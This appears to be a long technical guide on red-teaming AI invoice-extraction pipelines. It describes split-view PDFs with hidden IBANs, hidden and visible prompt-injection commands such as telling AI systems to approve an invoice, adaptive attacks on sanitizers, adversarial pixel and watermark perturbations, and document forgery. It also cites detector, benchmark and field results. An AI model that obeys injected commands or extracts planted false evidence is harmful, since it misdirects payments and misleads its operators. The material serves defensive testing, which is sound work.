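Three Anthropic models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, were vulnerable to the same 15 gaps, although they differ a lot in ability. GPT-5.4 had 21 exposed gaps through OpenAI's own API and 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. A model that receives only the extracted text cannot compare it with the page, so better reasoning will not reveal that the supplier printed a different IBAN.

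Changes to the ingestion software can arrive with a new model. GPT-5.5 had 18 exposed gaps, three fewer than GPT-5.4. The three that were no longer exposed all involve hiding text by geometry, for example by placing it outside the page. Azure had stopped the same three, plus one reading-order gap. The likelier cause of GPT-5.5's lower count is a filter in front of it, but a buyer who saw only the model names might credit the model itself.

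Gemini's web chat had no exposed gaps on one-page files, so Liu and Ming added harmless pages and kept the attack on the last page. The count was still 0 of 25 at 40 and 80 pages, but it rose to 21 at 120 pages. They could not see inside the service, but their explanation is that it gives the model page images for short documents and extracted text for long ones, perhaps to save money. The service doesn't tell users about the switch. At 120 pages, the web chat also had more exposed gaps than Gemini's API, which had 12, so the web chat probably uses a different extractor.

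A criminal could therefore try adding a hundred pages of terms and conditions to an invoice. Testers should submit files through the same route as the working system, because a clean result in a vendor's web chat is no evidence about its API. They should also try the same attack at several page counts, up to the longest file the system accepts.

Running a model on the company's own computers does not remove the problem either. Liu and Ming tested two popular programs for this, Ollama and LM Studio, by checking the model's input instead of its answers. Ollama passed the false text to the model for 16 of the gaps, and LM Studio for 17. Both programs ignored one kind of semantic override, but only because their extractors do not support the PDF feature it uses.

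A buyer can also use the disagreements between extractors to find out roughly which one a vendor's product contains. A four-page file combining four of the gaps produced a different text in each of the 16 stacks. In a working product, later clean-up steps may obscure these differences. A supplier would find it harder to identify the extractor, because it seldom sees the text that the buyer's software extracts.

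Office documents have the same weakness. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) reports 31 channels through which ten text extractors can return content that differs from the visible document. Five attacks built from these channels, again containing no instructions, misled all eight chat assistants and coding agents in the study. A tester whose company accepts invoices as Word or Excel files should test those formats too.

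### False evidence and commands

Liu and Ming's attacks make the model treat a false statement about the document as true. *Prompt injection* instead makes the model follow text in the document as if it were an instruction. Either kind of text can be visible or hidden.

| | False evidence | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | A forged gross total of 7,440.00 | A footnote that tells AI systems to approve the invoice |
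| Hidden | A second IBAN in invisible text | The same instruction in invisible text |

The tester needs examples of each kind, because a system that resists one may fail on another. A model that ignores any instructions on an invoice can still return the hidden IBAN, because it is meant to copy IBANs, and a pipeline that strips out all invisible text will still let the footnote through.

A command aimed at an extraction model could tell it to put a particular account number in the IBAN field, without mentioning approval. This might work even if a later program makes the approval decision. False evidence would produce the same wrong record, so the tester may need to rerun the file with the command reworded as a plain statement to find out whether the model responded to the command or to the false evidence.

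Not everyone uses these terms the same way. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls both kinds "prompt injection" and distinguishes them as *data injection* and *instruction injection*. This affects how to read the paper's headline result, because most of the injections it reports were false evidence.

### What people hide in real files

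The team searched 196,682 real résumés that hireEZ, a recruitment technology company, had collected between 2019 and 2025. Its main detector first applies rules to find text that a person could not see, such as tiny letters or letters in the background colour. GPT-5 then judges whether the hidden text is a deliberate attempt to manipulate screening. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%. In over 90% of them, the hidden text listed skills, work experience or phrases from the job advertisement rather than commands. Software could mistake these for the applicant's own qualifications.

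The 1% figure could be too high or too low. A manual check suggests that about 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms, caused by, for example, decorative text and fragments of watermarks. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues nevertheless call their estimate a lower bound, because the detector may have missed some cases. They found no missed cases in a sample of 100 résumés that had passed two detectors, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3% among such résumés, three times the rate they measured.

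In the dataset covering the longest period, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University article, reports a sevenfold increase between July 2024 and November 2025. This presumably refers to the estimated number of such résumés, since their share fell over that period while the total number of résumés grew. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, cautions in the article that some applicants may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text.

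For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job. Some applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before language models were common in hiring, so the habit probably began as a way to fool simple keyword searches. People hide whatever kind of text the software is built to find. On a résumé that is a list of skills, and on an invoice it would be an amount or an account number.

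SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a September 2025 case in which an email claimed to deliver an invoice from Booking.com. Its invisible text combined a command to any "LLM" to classify the email as benign with false evidence that it was a standard, low-risk invoice notification. The attachment exploited a Windows vulnerability to run the attacker's code. The hidden text targeted an AI scanner for malicious email, and the invoice was only bait. The findings come from StrongestLayer, a security vendor, and SC Media does not name any scanner that the text fooled. Still, many invoices arrive by email, and such a scanner may examine them before the extraction system does.

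### CrackedPDFs

In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) built a benchmark for detecting hidden commands in PDFs before they are converted to plain text. They generated 4,983 one-page documents from 14 templates, including invoices and receipts, and turned them into 29,322 files, of which 9,774 contain a hidden command. The harmless files include *confounders*, variants of the same base documents that make it harder for a detector to succeed just by recognising traces left by the program that generated the files.

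The main detector used the extracted text and features of the PDF's structure, such as the position and visibility of text. On 2,919 test files, it found 971 of the 973 hidden commands and raised 78 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.960. PromptGuard, a general classifier for prompt injection, received only the extracted text and found 25.2% of the commands. The better of the two models that used only structure had an F1 of 0.651.

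On a subset with 973 commands and 973 confounders, the main detector's accuracy was 95.9%, which means about 80 errors. Nearly all of the 78 false alarms must therefore have been confounders. The detector wrongly flagged about 8% of the confounders and almost none of the clean originals. In an accounts department, the false alarm rate would depend on how many honest invoices resemble the confounders, which the benchmark does not measure.

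Thienpreecha and Subramanian rejected a perfect score from a model that looked only at words, because they had wrapped every hidden command in the same marker words and the model relied on these, much as classifiers had relied on the codes stamped on old tobacco documents. They removed the markers before testing the main detector. The detector still failed on acrostics, which spell out a command with the first letters of words or lines, when it had not been trained on them. It scored the file with the command above its confounder in only 42.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

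The benchmark contains no scans, no real-world files and no attackers who adapt to the detector. It measures only detection, so it does not show whether an extraction model would have followed the commands. It also does not show how the detector would handle a hidden IBAN, which looks like ordinary invoice text.

### What each defence catches

An attack can be hidden or visible, and it can supply false evidence or a command. No single defence covers all four combinations. The table below omits visible false evidence because none of these defences addresses it.

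| Defence | Hidden or altered evidence | Hidden command | Visible command | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only the rendered page | Keeps it out | Keeps it out | No effect | Processing time and misread characters |
| Compare the page with the extracted text | Flags it | Flags it | No effect | More processing and false alarms |
| Scan the file's structure | Flags known methods | Flags known methods | No effect | Some honest files flagged |
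| Detect hidden prompts | Mostly misses it | Flags familiar wording | No effect | Depends on the detector |
| Give the model no power to act | No effect | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Fewer automatic actions |

**Reading only the rendered page** means turning every page into an image and discarding the file's own text. Liu and Ming consider it the strongest defence against split-view PDFs if the service applies it to documents of every length. However, the system loses the file's exact characters. A digital invoice normally contains its IBAN as clean text, but a model may misread it from pixels.

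Software may also detect text on a rendered page that a person would miss. In *PhantomLint*, Murray (2025) found that an OCR program could read almost-white letters on a white background, so his tool blurs low-contrast areas before reading them. A tester should try very faint text on any system that relies on rendering.

**Comparing the page with the extracted text** keeps the exact characters and uses the image as a check. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built a second detector that uses GPT-5 to flag extracted text that isn't visible in the page images. An estimated 92.7% of its alarms were correct, compared with 86.1% for their rule-based detector. But it took 24.8 seconds per résumé instead of 1.35 and cost 134 times as much, or about a cent. It sometimes flagged plainly visible text as hidden, especially in long documents.

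*Content masking attacks against information-based services*, by Liu, Lu and colleagues, describes a narrower comparison by the PDF Mirage team. Their method draws each character from the font inside the file, reads the drawing with OCR, and compares the result with the character code. This can expose a font that draws the wrong letters, but it would probably miss ordinary hidden text, whose letters match their codes.

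For invoices, a company could extract one record from the page image and another from the file's text, then compare only the most important fields, the IBAN and the gross total. If the IBANs differ and only one passes its checksum, a misreading is the likely cause. If both pass, someone should check the file, because a misread IBAN seldom passes by chance. The comparison has to use the original file, since printing and rescanning it would remove the hidden text.

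**Scanning the file's structure** means searching the PDF for features that can make the two texts differ, without drawing the page. Liu and Ming's scanner took less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper, while rendering and OCR took more than 20. It recognised all 25 of their gaps, but they had written its rules for those gaps, so this is little evidence of how well it would recognise new ones. Its false alarm rate varies by type of gap. It flagged only 0.46% of 5,000 PDFs from the web and 0.02% of 4,722 academic papers for semantic overrides, but 6.81% of the papers for font decoding, because common academic typesetting software often leaves out the table of letters. The researchers inspected 30 of the papers flagged for font decoding and found no attacks. They recommend using the scanner to choose which files to check further, not to block them. Invoicing programs may have their own quirks,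 so a buyer would need to measure the false alarm rates on the documents it receives.

**Hidden-prompt detectors** look for invisible text that is worded like a command. PhantomLint first compares each block of text with ten typical phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. It then renders the area around any suspicious block, reads it with OCR, and reports words that appear in the file but not in the image. On 3,257 accepted papers from a machine learning conference, it raised three false alarms (about 0.092%) and took an average of 68 seconds per paper.

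PhantomLint also found the hidden commands in all 113 real documents that Murray had collected, but this was a fairly easy test because he had found most of those documents by searching Google for phrases much like the ones on the tool's list. A command in unusual words might never reach the OCR step, and a hidden IBAN almost certainly would not. General detectors can also miss hidden text. On 10,000 résumés, of which 1% had hidden text, PromptGuard found 5% of the cases and PromptArmor, a similar tool, found 7%. DataSentinel found 87%, but fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct.

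**Giving the extraction model no power to act** limits it to returning a record. It cannot send email, look up other files or approve a payment. A command to approve the invoice, hidden or visible, then has little effect, although the model may still obey a command to change the IBAN. Where a model has to act, restrictions can reduce the number of tasks it completes. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) cites results for CaMeL, a system that limits what an AI agent may do. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 53.6% of its ordinary tasks. In the paper's own tests, an agent with no defence completed 83.0%. Reading an invoice requires no actions, so the same restriction should have very little effect on an extraction system's performance.

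Keeping the document separate from the instructions may also help. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) tested channel separation, a defence that presumably does this, on synthetic résumés with hidden commands. Channel separation alone stopped every attack, while all his filters combined, without it, let 16.7% through. But it would not protect against a false IBAN, because the model is supposed to treat an IBAN as data.

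### Tests designed against the defence

A defence can look perfect because it was tested only on old attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a *sanitizer*, a language model that rewrites incoming text to remove suspected commands before an AI agent reads it. It cut attack success from 57.7% to zero on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for such agents. They then attacked it in three stages, moving to the next only when the previous one had failed. The first used an existing attack. The second disguised the command as trustworthy background information, sometimes beside an obviously malicious decoy. In the third, another language model with information about the defence revised the attack up to ten times, using earlier successes and failures as a guide.

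| Defence | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

PromptArmor's published attack success rate on AgentDojo was 0.47%. These experiments used one part of the benchmark and models from the time of GPT-4o, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's systems. The size of the change is the more lasting result. A tester who stopped after the first stage would have concluded that no attack could beat the sanitizer.

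Liu and Ming found a similar weakness in Kimi. Its filter removed most hidden paragraphs but often missed a few hidden characters attached to visible ones. When the page showed the review code LARK-27, the model could return it with "XQ9" added to the end. A tester who tried only hidden paragraphs would conclude that the filter worked, but a single hidden digit attached to an invoice total could make the model extract the wrong amount.

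To test a defence properly, the tester needs to know how it works and try to get around it. A sensible procedure is to freeze the defence, choose one harmful result, such as a different IBAN in an approved record, and allow a set number of attempts. If the defence scans for commands, the tester should use false evidence instead. If it compares the page with the text, the tester can look for cases where both routes produce the same error. The final report should state the number of attempts.

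The attack must also leave the original task possible. In some AgentDojo tasks, the injected text replaced the items and amounts of a bill that the agent was supposed to pay, so the agent would have failed even if it had ignored the attack. Agent Security Bench forced the attacker's tools on the agent and then counted their use as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. An invoice with a hidden command should therefore still show its real total and IBAN, so that a model that ignores the command can extract them correctly.

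### Files that return no text

Some files cause lost text or errors rather than false text. An interrupted upload may leave half a PDF, a supplier may send a password-protected file, or a font may be so incomplete that the extractor stops. Liu and Ming classify lost text and errors separately, as failures of availability, and quite a few occurred in their tests. LM Studio timed out on three of the 25 gap files, apparently because it could not handle the garbled characters. The detector that compared résumés with their page images also timed out on some long files, mostly those over 20 pages.

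A failure of this kind delays the invoice but does not send money to the wrong person, as long as the pipeline reports it. If the extractor returns an empty text and the software passes it on, a model that has to fill required fields may invent the whole record. Some pipelines try a second extractor when the first one fails. This can recover the text of a legitimate invoice, but an attacker could also use it to steer a file to the weaker extractor. The tester should force the first extractor to fail and then repeat the split-view tests on the second.

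Partly lost text is harder to notice than a complete failure. If an extractor drops only the last page of an invoice, the model can report a subtotal as the gross total. The lost page is a failure of availability, but if the pipeline then approves the subtotal, the tester should also record a silent error. Comparing the number of pages in the file with the number that produced text will catch many of these cases, but it won't catch a single line missing from a page.

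A tester can make a small set of broken files from the example invoice by cutting it off at various points, removing a font or adding a password. Some viewers repair damaged files without telling the user, so a clerk may be able to read an invoice that the extractor rejects. For each file, the system should either extract the right values or send the invoice to a person with a reason, within a fixed time. Putting a broken file in the middle of a normal batch is also useful. If one bad PDF holds up the invoices behind it, or if repeated attempts to process it create duplicate records, an attacker could disrupt the whole department without changing any amounts.

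## Pixel changes computed to mislead the model

Turning every page into an image removes the hidden text of a split-view PDF, but it doesn't help if a criminal has altered the image itself. Suppose the criminal slightly changes the brightness of thousands of pixels on the example invoice. A clerk sees a faint grain and still reads the supplier's IBAN, but the model returns the criminal's IBAN.

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input that an attacker finds by optimisation against a model. Accidental noise and visible edits work differently:

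| Change | Origin | Total a person reads | Total the model returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental noise | A scanner, camera or compression | 1,440.00 | Usually 1440.00 |
| Adversarial perturbation | A program searches for pixel changes that alter the output | 1,440.00 | 7440.00 |
| Visible edit | Someone retypes the total | 7,440.00 | 7440.00 |

Unlike the visible edit, the perturbation makes the record unfaithful, so a clerk who compares the record with the page can catch it.

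### How the attacker finds the change

Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*, express the attacker's problem as a formula:

minimise γ · L(φ(x + δ), q, y*), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here *x* is the page image, δ is the change to its pixels, *q* is the question or instruction, and φ is the resizing and other processing before the image reaches the model. The loss *L* is low when the model gives the answer *y\** a high probability. In a *targeted* attack, *y\** is a false answer and γ is 1, so the attacker makes that answer more likely. In an *untargeted* attack, *y\** is the true answer and γ is −1, so the attacker makes that answer less likely and accepts any wrong output.

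For example, if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, and the model gives the criminal's IBAN a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9. Raising the probability to 0.9 cuts the loss to about 0.1.

The budget ε keeps the change small by limiting how far each pixel value can move. On a scale of 0 to 255, ε = 8 lets a pixel of 200 end up anywhere from 192 to 208. The usual method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It calculates how changing each pixel would affect the loss, moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that helps the attack, pulls back any that exceed the budget, and repeats.

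Random noise of the same size has much less effect because the changes mostly cancel out. Suppose each of *n* pixels can raise or lower a model's score by the same amount *a*. Choosing the right direction for every pixel moves the score by *na*, but choosing at random typically moves it by only about √*n* · *a*. An A4 page at 100 dots per inch has almost a million pixels, so the optimised change is about 1,000 times as effective as random noise. Real models are more complicated, but this is roughly why a system can cope with dirty scans and still fail on a nearly clean page with optimised pixel changes.

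### What the attacker can see

A *white-box* attacker has the model's weights and can calculate gradients. A *black-box* attacker can only submit files and see the output, sometimes with a confidence score. A *transfer* attacker optimises the file on a model he can download, then sends it to a different model. A supplier who knows which open model the buyer runs could make a white-box attack, but he would need a black-box or transfer attack against a rented commercial VLM.

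Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, ran a black-box attack on DeepSeek-OCR, a VLM built for reading documents, using only the text it returned. Their program makes two versions of the page, one with a random pattern added and one with it subtracted, and compares the transcripts to estimate which direction of change helps the attack. The attack takes up to 181 queries per page. None of the nine pages in their pilot met the criterion for success, and attempts to make the model write a chosen text also failed.

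Nine failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%. The success criterion was also extreme, because the new transcript had to be at most 5% similar to the original. One wrong digit in an IBAN would leave the similarity above 99%, so the pilot is weak evidence about the errors that matter most on an invoice.

### Counterfeit Answers

Pintore and colleagues made white-box attacks on Pix2Struct and Donut, two small models that answer questions about page images without OCR. They used 1,000 invoices with five questions each. In the whole-page setting they could change any pixel slightly, while in the patch setting they could make much larger changes, but only within a square in the bottom-right corner, with sides 15% as long as the page's shorter side. On an A4 invoice the square would be about 3 cm wide, the size of a stamp or logo.

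| Targeted attack on one answer | Pix2Struct | Donut |
|---|---|---|
| Whole page: largest change per pixel | 8 | 32 |
| Whole page: success | Nearly 100% | Just below 80% |
| Patch: largest change per pixel | 96 | 96 |
| Patch: success | Almost 100% | Below 20% |

An attack counted as successful only if the model's answer exactly matched the attacker's. Donut resisted better than Pix2Struct, even though the whole-page attack on Donut had four times the budget and five times as many steps. When the attacker wanted two chosen answers from the same page, the success rate fell almost to zero on Donut and declined more gradually on Pix2Struct. A criminal would therefore find it easier to change only the IBAN than to change the total as well.

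The chosen answers were phrases such as "Retry" and "No Answer". Pintore and colleagues say the method extends to any text, including amounts, but they did not test amounts or account numbers. An IBAN may be harder to produce, because one wrong character among 22 will normally make the checksum fail.

They also measured *collateral damage*, the share of other answers on the page that come out wrong, and found it low. This is hard to reconcile with the models' accuracy on clean invoices. Pix2Struct scored 51.27% and Donut 41.14% on ANLS, a text similarity measure that gives partial credit for near misses, so at least about 49% and 59% of their answers were not exact even without an attack. Low collateral damage presumably means that the attack changed few of the other answers.

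The model's poor accuracy on clean invoices matters more for the untargeted attack, which Pintore and colleagues call *Denial of Answer*. The attack used a single optimisation step and had a high success rate on one question, but any answer that differed from the correct one counted as a success, so about half of the clean invoices would have counted too. The targeted results don't have this problem, because a model is very unlikely to answer "Retry" to an ordinary invoice.

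### Combined changes to text, layout and image

In pipelines that start with OCR, an attacker can change more than the page image. A model such as LayoutLMv3 also receives the words and a box marking the position of each word or line. In *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen Tien and Le (2025) changed all three inputs on datasets of forms (FUNSD), receipts (CORD and SROIE) and questions about documents (DocVQA).

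They measured layout changes by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area shared by the old and new boxes divided by the total area they cover, and required an IoU of at least 0.9, 0.75 or 0.6. At 0.6, a box can slide sideways by up to a quarter of its width, and at 0.9 by about 5%. They could replace up to 10% of the characters. They also moved the pixels along with the box and could add one of 12 image effects, such as blur or shadow.

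These are the F1 points that LayoutLMv3 lost when they changed whole lines with an IoU of at least 0.6:

| Change | FUNSD, random boxes | FUNSD, optimised boxes | SROIE, random boxes | SROIE, optimised boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 7.94 | 13.32 | 0.46 | 5.59 |
| Boxes and pixels | 16.24 | 13.24 | 0.29 | 6.34 |
| Boxes and text | 16.55 | 22.78 | 23.02 | 26.12 |
| Boxes, pixels and text | 28.91 | 29.18 | 23.42 | 28.18 |

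The largest loss, 29.18 points, is barely more than the 28.91 from random shifts. Optimisation made more difference when only small changes were allowed. With an IoU of at least 0.9, optimised boxes lowered the score on FUNSD by 6.50 points and random ones by 0.54.

Attacks prepared on LayoutLMv3 also worked on some other models. LayoutLMv2 lost 55.54 points on FUNSD, compared with 40.82 from random changes, but ERNIE-Layout lost only 6.72. GPT-4.1 mini, which received the text and boxes without the image, lost 3.37 points on FUNSD and 6.83 on SROIE.

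A supplier could not easily carry out this attack, because the buyer's OCR software creates the boxes. Nguyen Tien and Le changed the boxes directly, so their results show how sensitive the second model is to bad OCR output, but not whether anyone can produce that output by altering an invoice. A clerk would also probably notice if one character in ten were wrong on the page itself.

### Watermarks

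A watermark is a more practical disguise, since documents often have "COPY" or "CONFIDENTIAL" printed across them. *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* (2020) used watermarks against OCR, and Han, Dang and colleagues applied the idea to VLMs in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (2026). They repeated the word "confidential" across each page and optimised only the pixels inside its letters, about 8% of the page. The attack is white-box, but the attacker doesn't need to know what questions the model will be asked. It makes the model's internal representation of the page as different as possible from that of the clean page.

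They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly on the clean page, which avoids the problem with Denial of Answer. These are the shares that then failed on 1,285 pages:

| Watermark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.01% | 8.90% |
| With random noise of similar strength | 5.21% | 8.29% |
| Optimised | 96.81% | 71.93% |

The brightness of the letters could change by up to half of the full range, but the pages remained readable. Fifteen volunteers said that all the original text was legible in 97.9% of their ratings of pages altered to mislead Qwen, compared with 99.2% for clean pages. When Han and colleagues placed the watermark mainly in the background, rather than over the text, on a sample of 200 pages, 99.05% of the attacks on Qwen still worked, but only 21.62% of those on InternVL did.

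The attack is untargeted, and a refusal or an empty answer counts as a success, so the 96.81% does not measure how often a criminal could get his own IBAN into a record. In one example, Qwen answered "100,000,000 pounds" instead of 26,761. A limit on invoice amounts would probably catch that error.

### Closed models

The watermarks transferred poorly between different kinds of model. Pages optimised on Qwen caused 12.29% of InternVL's answers to fail, only slightly more than the 9.46% from an ordinary watermark. Transfer within a family was much stronger, and 50.07% of the attacks that worked on the 8B InternVL model also worked on the 2B one. Buyers may therefore be at greater risk if their commercial model is built on an open one.

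Transfer attacks can work on closed VLMs. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used five open models to compute changes to photographs that would make other models describe a different picture. In August 2026 they tested 1,000 pairs of images on each of five recent commercial models. The attack succeeded 61.4% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and averaged 66.7% across all five.

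These images were only 224 pixels wide, and an attack succeeded if another model judged that the description shared the target's subject. Making a VLM describe a dog as a boat is very different from making it misread one account number while reading the rest of a dense page correctly. *Skeletonization-Based Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision Language Model's Mathematical Text Recognition* (2026) comes closer to document extraction. It used an open OCR model to alter images of formulas and then tested them on ChatGPT, though a formula is much shorter than an invoice.

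None of these experiments measured how often an attacker can make a current closed VLM return a chosen total or IBAN from a full invoice. The document attacks with high success rates were white-box attacks on older open models, and the high success rates on current closed models were for attacks on photographs.

### Printing, resizing and compression

An attack that works may stop working if the image is transformed before it reaches the model, for example by being printed and photographed. A tester can measure how often this happens with the *destruction rate*, defined in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) as the share of working attacks that stop working after a transformation.

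Printing and scanning tend to destroy small pixel changes. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) presented images that made Tesseract read words as their opposites, and some of them still worked after printing and scanning. But changes large enough to survive scanning generally added more noise than Tesseract could handle.

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) printed blank ballot bubbles with faint patterns designed to make software count them as filled. Printing and scanning greatly weakened the attacks, but two of the six models remained very vulnerable. The models only had to classify images of 40 by 50 pixels as filled or blank, so they were much easier to mislead than a model reading an IBAN would be. Printing and scanning would not weaken an attack on an invoice that arrives by email and stays digital.

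Many digital pipelines resize pages. When Han and colleagues limited the longer side of the page to between 1,280 and 1,920 pixels, the attack's success rate on Qwen fell from 97.62% to between 17% and 25%. On InternVL, it was still between 49% and 67%. An attacker can prepare for resizing by optimising the pixel changes at several sizes at once, which raised the success rate on Qwen to between 23% and 41% under the same limits.

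Compression is a weak defence against the photograph attacks. In a smaller test on six commercial models, JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced the success rate of Jia and colleagues' attack from 85.5% to 80.3%. The strongest of the six defences they tested, a program trained to remove perturbations, reduced it to 58.7%. But Sun and colleagues warn that JPEG compression can erase the much weaker signal that their black-box search relies on, so the effect of compression depends on the attack.

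### Would a fraudster bother?

For most fraudsters, plain forgery is easier than computing pixel changes. Retyping the IBAN in a PDF editor takes a minute, works on every model that reads accurately, and survives printing. *Simple Transparent Adversarial Examples* (2021) similarly argues that, for OCR, alterations anyone can make with free online tools are a greater risk than computed ones. One of its examples is text on a cheque that a scanner reads but a person overlooks.

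A perturbation has an advantage over a visible forgery when someone checks the page but not the extracted record. A clerk who knows the supplier's IBAN would notice a forged one, but a perturbed invoice would still appear to show the correct IBAN while the model extracted a different one. A perturbation might also suit a dishonest supplier who wants an overpayment, because the invoice would show the correct total and the supplier could blame the buyer's software.

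Even if no one ever attacks a system this way, a worst-case test can expose weaknesses that a test with ordinary noise would miss. A tester who added only random noise to the watermarks would have concluded that Qwen was safe. Ordinary scans may not trigger the weakness, since an accidental change is very unlikely to resemble an optimised one.

### Testing the example invoice

A tester could choose a valid IBAN that differs from the supplier's, optimise the page's pixels so that an open VLM reads that IBAN, save the file, and submit it through the working pipeline. The controls would be the original invoice saved in the same way and a copy with random noise of the same magnitude. The tester should attack the whole page, because results on fragments may not hold for full pages. *AIRRI* (2026) found that GOT-OCR, a model built for full pages, got 19% to 20% of characters wrong on isolated lines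 under a small perturbation, but almost none on complete pages.

An attack may fail only because its method is poor. Against Donut, the standard loss stopped improving before the model gave the attacker's chosen answer, so Pintore and colleagues wrote a new loss that ignores the parts of that answer the model already gets right. An attack that can change every pixel by any amount should always succeed, but one of Mahmood and colleagues' ballot models still classified 64% of images correctly under such an attack. The computer had rounded the gradients to zero, so the attack could not use them to choose how to change the pixels. With a different loss, the model's accuracy fell to zero at a budget of only 4.

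A tester should therefore raise the budget until the attack succeeds, and distrust a success rate that hardly changes as the budget rises. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks on Phi-3.5-Vision succeeded about 2% of the time at every budget tested, while those on FastVLM succeeded at least 26% of the time. Phi's flat rate could mean that it is more robust or that the attack did not suit it.

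## Forged and AI-generated documents

A forger puts a false amount or account number on the invoice itself and needs the model to read it correctly, unlike an attacker who computes pixel changes to make the model misread the invoice. When the forgery works, the extracted record accurately matches a fake document.

An invoice or receipt can be false in four ways:

| Kind | Example | Possible traces in the image |
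|---|---|---|
| Altered genuine document | Someone changes the total from 1,440.00 to 7,440.00 | Differences in font, noise or compression around the new digits |
| Invented document | Someone makes an invoice that the supplier never issued | Signs of the program or AI model that drew it |
| Reused genuine document | An employee claims the same taxi receipt twice | Usually none |
| Genuine document, false transaction | A supplier bills for goods it never delivered | None |

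Image analysis can help only with altered and invented documents, and occasionally with reused ones. If a supplier bills for goods it never delivered, the invoice comes from its ordinary accounting program, so the image has no signs of tampering.

Generative AI is a way of altering or inventing documents, so it doesn't add a fifth kind. An image can also be AI-generated without being fraudulent. If an employee used an AI tool to sharpen a dark photo of a real receipt, a detector could correctly report the use of AI, but the finance department would consider it a false alarm.

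Perfect extraction detects none of the four. A perfect model returns the same record whether the supplier charged 7,440.00 or someone altered the total to that amount, so a program that receives only the record can't tell the difference. A perfect model also never sends the invoice to a clerk by accident, as a poor model might when it has trouble reading the altered digits.

### What an edit leaves behind

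*Leveraging Contrastive Learning for a Similarity-Guided Tampered Document Data Generation Pipeline* (Dhouib, Vanier and colleagues, 2026) lists five common ways to alter a document image. *Copy-move* takes text from elsewhere on the same page, and *splicing* takes it from another document. *Insertion* adds new text, *inpainting* removes text by filling in the background, and *coverage* hides text under a patch of similar background. Any of these can leave a mismatch between the changed area and the rest of the page, for example in sharpness, alignment or noise pattern.

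*Scanned documents forensics* (Gardella, 2025) uses a colour artefact that scanning leaves on genuine characters. Characters inserted into the image afterwards lack this artefact, so a detector can look for its absence even when the font matches.

Reusing a document can also leave a trace in the image if the second copy is a photo of a screen. *Receipt Replay OOD* (2026) is a small test set of 497 photos of real receipts and 804 photos of receipts on phone and laptop screens. It uses receipts mainly as a stand-in for identity cards, which are hard to publish for legal and privacy reasons. In an expenses department, a photo of a screen is weak evidence of fraud, because many legitimate receipts arrive by email and never exist on paper. An employee who submits the original photo a second time leaves no trace in the image.

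### What the field figures count

AppZen, which sells expense-auditing software, reported that the AI-generated share of the receipts it flagged as fake rose from 0% in March 2025 to 70.8% by mid-May 2026. The data covered 1,471 receipts from 174 companies. The 0% figure is plausible because OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o only in late March 2025, but it may also reflect that AppZen's software could not yet recognise AI-generated receipts.

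The 70.8% is the AI-generated share of the fakes AppZen caught, not the share of all receipts that are fraudulent, so it depends on which fakes the software is good at catching. Suppose employees submit 100 AI-generated fakes and 100 made in an ordinary photo editor, and the software catches 80 of the AI-generated ones and 33 of the others. The AI-generated share of the fakes it caught would be 80/113, or 70.8%, although the true share is half. AppZen also sells fraud-detection software, which is a reason to want independent figures. I still think the rise from zero is real, because it is hard to see how a change in the software alone could produce one that large.

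Expense fraud can be committed without generative AI, as in a Norwegian case where an officer's altered travel receipts were discovered by chance. Because discovery can depend on luck, counts of detected fraud leave out an unknown number of cases.

Experienced people's impressions have the same problem. In *Expenses fraud*, published by ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, one accountant says he has yet to see an AI-generated receipt that would fool him. He may be right, but someone who had approved a convincing fake without noticing would probably say the same.

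### From "Find it!" to DocForge-Bench

To measure what a detector misses, a tester needs documents whose history is known. In 2018 the "Find it!" contest gave researchers a set of receipts that included forgeries people had made with various tools. Its successor, *Find it again* (2023), contains 988 scanned receipts, 163 of which have realistic fraudulent changes. Both sets are small, but they contain forgeries by people who tried to make their changes look right, which is unusual in this field.

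*DocForge-Bench* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 forgery detectors on eight datasets, including the receipts from *Find it again*. Seven detectors were designed for photographs in general and seven for documents. The team used them all as published, without retraining, because companies that adopt a detector seldom have labelled forgeries of their own.

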